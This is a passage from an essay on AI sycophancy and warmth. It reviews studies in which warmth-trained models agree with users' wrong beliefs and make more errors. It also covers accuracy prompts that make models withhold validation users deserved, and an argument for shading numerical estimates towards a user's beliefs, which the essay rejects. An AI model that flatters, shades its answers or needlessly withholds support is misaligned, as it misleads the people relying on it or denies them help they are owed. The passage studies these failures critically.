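The most serious technical objection is that changing a model's tone can change its judgement too. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite the replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer. They told it to preserve the exact meaning and factual accuracy, and checked a sample of 50 rewrites. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the warmer replies.

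The training examples changed only the delivery, yet the models' judgement got worse. On questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average than the originals. The paper's abstract reports larger increases, of 10 to 30 points.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
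|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question with deference or admiration for the AI | 5.2 |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The increase was especially large when the user was sad, which is when an assistant is most likely to adopt a warmer tone.

The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the training process alone did not cause the errors. Using a system prompt to ask the models to be warm, without further training, had smaller and less consistent effects, but one model's accuracy still fell by as much as 14 points when users stated wrong beliefs.

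Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three smaller models on a larger set of conversations from the same source, using either the original replies or warmer rewrites. Training on the original replies also made the models less reliable. Averaged over the three models and the four benchmarks both teams used, the warm versions scored about 2 points higher than the versions trained on the original replies, although nearly all of that difference came from one model.

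In the control experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues' cold training did little harm, while Shi and colleagues' neutral training did a lot. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, so the training itself may have done enough damage to hide a smaller effect of warmth. The 2-point difference also comes only from standard questions, and they tested questions in sad, angry, happy or desperate contexts separately. Shi and colleagues' result makes it less certain that warmth is the cause, but retraining a model to change its tone can damage its judgement either way.

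Shi and colleagues also tested a more selective approach, training models to be direct about maths and logic, professional about medicine, warm about emotional problems, and firm with users seeking agreement. After this training, Meta's Llama resisted agreeing in only 9.6 per cent of its answers on a sycophancy test, up from 3.7 per cent, and its coding got worse. This approach matches the tone to the subject more than to the person, so it would be of limited help to a distressed founder asking about retention.

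Their tests show that a developer can't assume a system prompt is safe just because it worked on another model. A prompt asking for warmth in every reply lowered GPT-4o mini's score on general knowledge questions from 73 to 62 per cent. The same prompt raised Llama's score on a maths test from 39 to 65 per cent, perhaps because the longer prompt helped it reason, but halved its score on medical reasoning.

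A more promising design would first judge the plan using only the relevant facts, then rewrite that judgement for the user in a separate step. A final check would compare the verdicts before and after rewriting. In Isley and colleagues' work on receptive language, rewriting preserved the verdict in 98 per cent of comments, which shows that such rewriting is feasible. The check is still needed because a 2 per cent failure rate would affect many people in a popular product. The hardest part would be separating facts from preferences in ordinary conversation, where people often mix the two in one sentence.

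### If most people choose the agreeable option

If people can choose an assistant's style, many may choose flattery. In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6 per cent of people chose the sycophantic assistant out of three, and the researchers did not detect any effect of the topic or the order in which people tried the assistants. They conclude that offering different styles is unlikely to be enough to prevent harm from sycophancy, and that prevention will depend mainly on changing the models.

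That experiment varied agreement, whereas the main proposal varies only tone. A founder who picked the gentlest option would still be corrected on the two-year figure, but in gentler words. The experiment is therefore a good argument against letting people choose agreement, but a weaker one against letting them choose the wording.

The gentlest wording might still hide the correction, which is why readers need to be able to restate it. The founder can also switch to another company's assistant that tells her the plan is brilliant, so a careful developer may lose her as a customer. Delivery that people like makes this less likely but can't prevent it.

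### What people want and what they want to want

If a founder says she wants encouragement and no criticism, criticising her plan may seem paternalistic, because she is an adult and it is her business.

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes between what people want and what they want to want. A smoker can want a cigarette while wishing she didn't. Similarly, a founder might want praise tonight and also want to be someone who faces bad news. An assistant that always satisfies the first desire may work against the second.

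Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) say in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that adapting a model to a user's preferences doesn't necessarily produce results the user would endorse on reflection, particularly when the system infers those preferences from behaviour. In *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), Kirk and several co-authors argue that the relationship with an AI can itself change what people want. The founder, for example, may be less willing to hear criticism partly because the assistant has praised her for months.

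The distinction can also excuse paternalism. An assistant that ignores what she asks for because it thinks it knows what she really wants takes the decision away from her. It should rely on what she has said about how she wants to be treated, such as her answer when it asked in advance. It could also ask a month later whether a correction was useful. If she has changed her mind, the newer answer should usually count.

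She can also decline an assessment. If she says "please don't review the forecast", the assistant can help with the menu and leave the forecast alone, as long as it doesn't imply that the forecast is sound. This respects her choice better than fake approval, which would leave her deciding whether to sign a lease based on false information. When the stakes are very high, the assistant could say once that the forecast has a serious problem and let her decide whether to hear the details.

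Trying to make an assistant more truthful can also make it needlessly unsupportive. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with a baseline prompt and with one telling them to prioritise accuracy. The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made seven of them withhold validation the user deserved more often, which the paper calls the "paternalism trap". About half of these new failures were severe.

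Different wording did not reliably solve the problem. On a smaller set of scenarios, a three-sentence accuracy prompt caused more validation failures in three of four assistants, and a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still caused more in two. A flip test should therefore also include cases where the user is right, or where her distress is reasonable, to see whether the assistant denies some people support that it gives to others.

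### Whose judgement stays fixed?

Giving everyone the same judgement could impose on all users the values of the few people who shaped the model. Kirk and colleagues note that a small number of developers and researchers usually decide how a model should behave, often with feedback from fewer than 100 people. They mention an older OpenAI system that described weddings mainly in Western terms. Personalisation could give people answers that fit their lives, but it could also reinforce their biases or stereotype them by where they live.

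The best reply is to treat facts, risks and contested values differently.

| Kind of question | Example | What stays the same | What may depend on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | How many trial customers left within three months? | The answer | The delivery |
| Risk | Should she put her savings into the company? | The chance and size of the loss | How much risk she accepts |
| Contested value | Should she hire her brother over a better-qualified stranger? | The likely consequences, and what each set of values implies | How much weight she gives to family duty |

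In the last case, the assistant might tell one founder to hire her brother and another to hire the stranger. This need not be mirroring, because the claim "if supporting your family matters more to you than the extra sales, hire your brother" should be the same for both founders, and only they can say whether the condition holds. In a flip test, different recommendations would pass if the users had stated different values, but fail if the assistant had changed its recommendation because it guessed someone's nationality.

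This doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone must still decide which values are contested. Most people would accept that reasonable families differ over hiring relatives. They would be less happy for an assistant to treat beating a child as a matter of taste, although some communities defend it. Developers can't avoid making such decisions, so they should at least publish them.

*Personalisation within bounds* (2023), an earlier paper by Kirk and colleagues, proposes that governments set the outer limits on personalisation. Organisations could add their own limits, and users could personalise freely within both. These limits don't guarantee accuracy, because a government could require an assistant to repeat a falsehood. Under the main proposal, that would still be a corrupted judgement.

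### Agreement as a way to keep people listening

Some agreement might help people accept a correction. Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo are studying this at MIT. LaMontagne reports in *AI Sycophancy* that they distinguish verbal sycophancy, such as flattery and reassurance, from numerical sycophancy, in which an AI moves its answer towards what the user believes.

The researchers are measuring both kinds of sycophancy in leading models, then observing how much people change their opinions when an AI is more or less sycophantic, and finally testing whether those people make better decisions. They also ask how confident people are at the start and how much sycophancy they notice. LaMontagne reports no results yet, but Zuo hopes to find the level of sycophancy that suits each user. For example, a nervous new employee might get more encouragement, and an experienced manager might get plain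 facts.

The main proposal lets the assistant adjust its encouragement, provided the encouragement is deserved, but not its numbers. There is a serious argument for adjusting the numbers too. Suppose the founder estimates that customers stay for 24 months and the evidence suggests 6. She finds 6 so implausible that she gives it a weight of only 0.2 and revises her estimate to 20.4 months. If the assistant said 14 instead, she might give that a weight of 0.5 and revise to 19, so the less accurate answer would leave her slightly closer to the truth.

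However, someone who trusted the assistant would end up at 14 months instead of 6, and might hire staff they couldn't afford. The founder would also have good reason to distrust the assistant if she found out that it had shaded its estimate to suit her. The assistant would do better to keep its estimate at 6 months and make that easier to believe. If seeing the trial data raised the weight she gave the estimate to 0.4, she would revise her own to 16.8 months, closer to the truth than the shaded answer would bring her.
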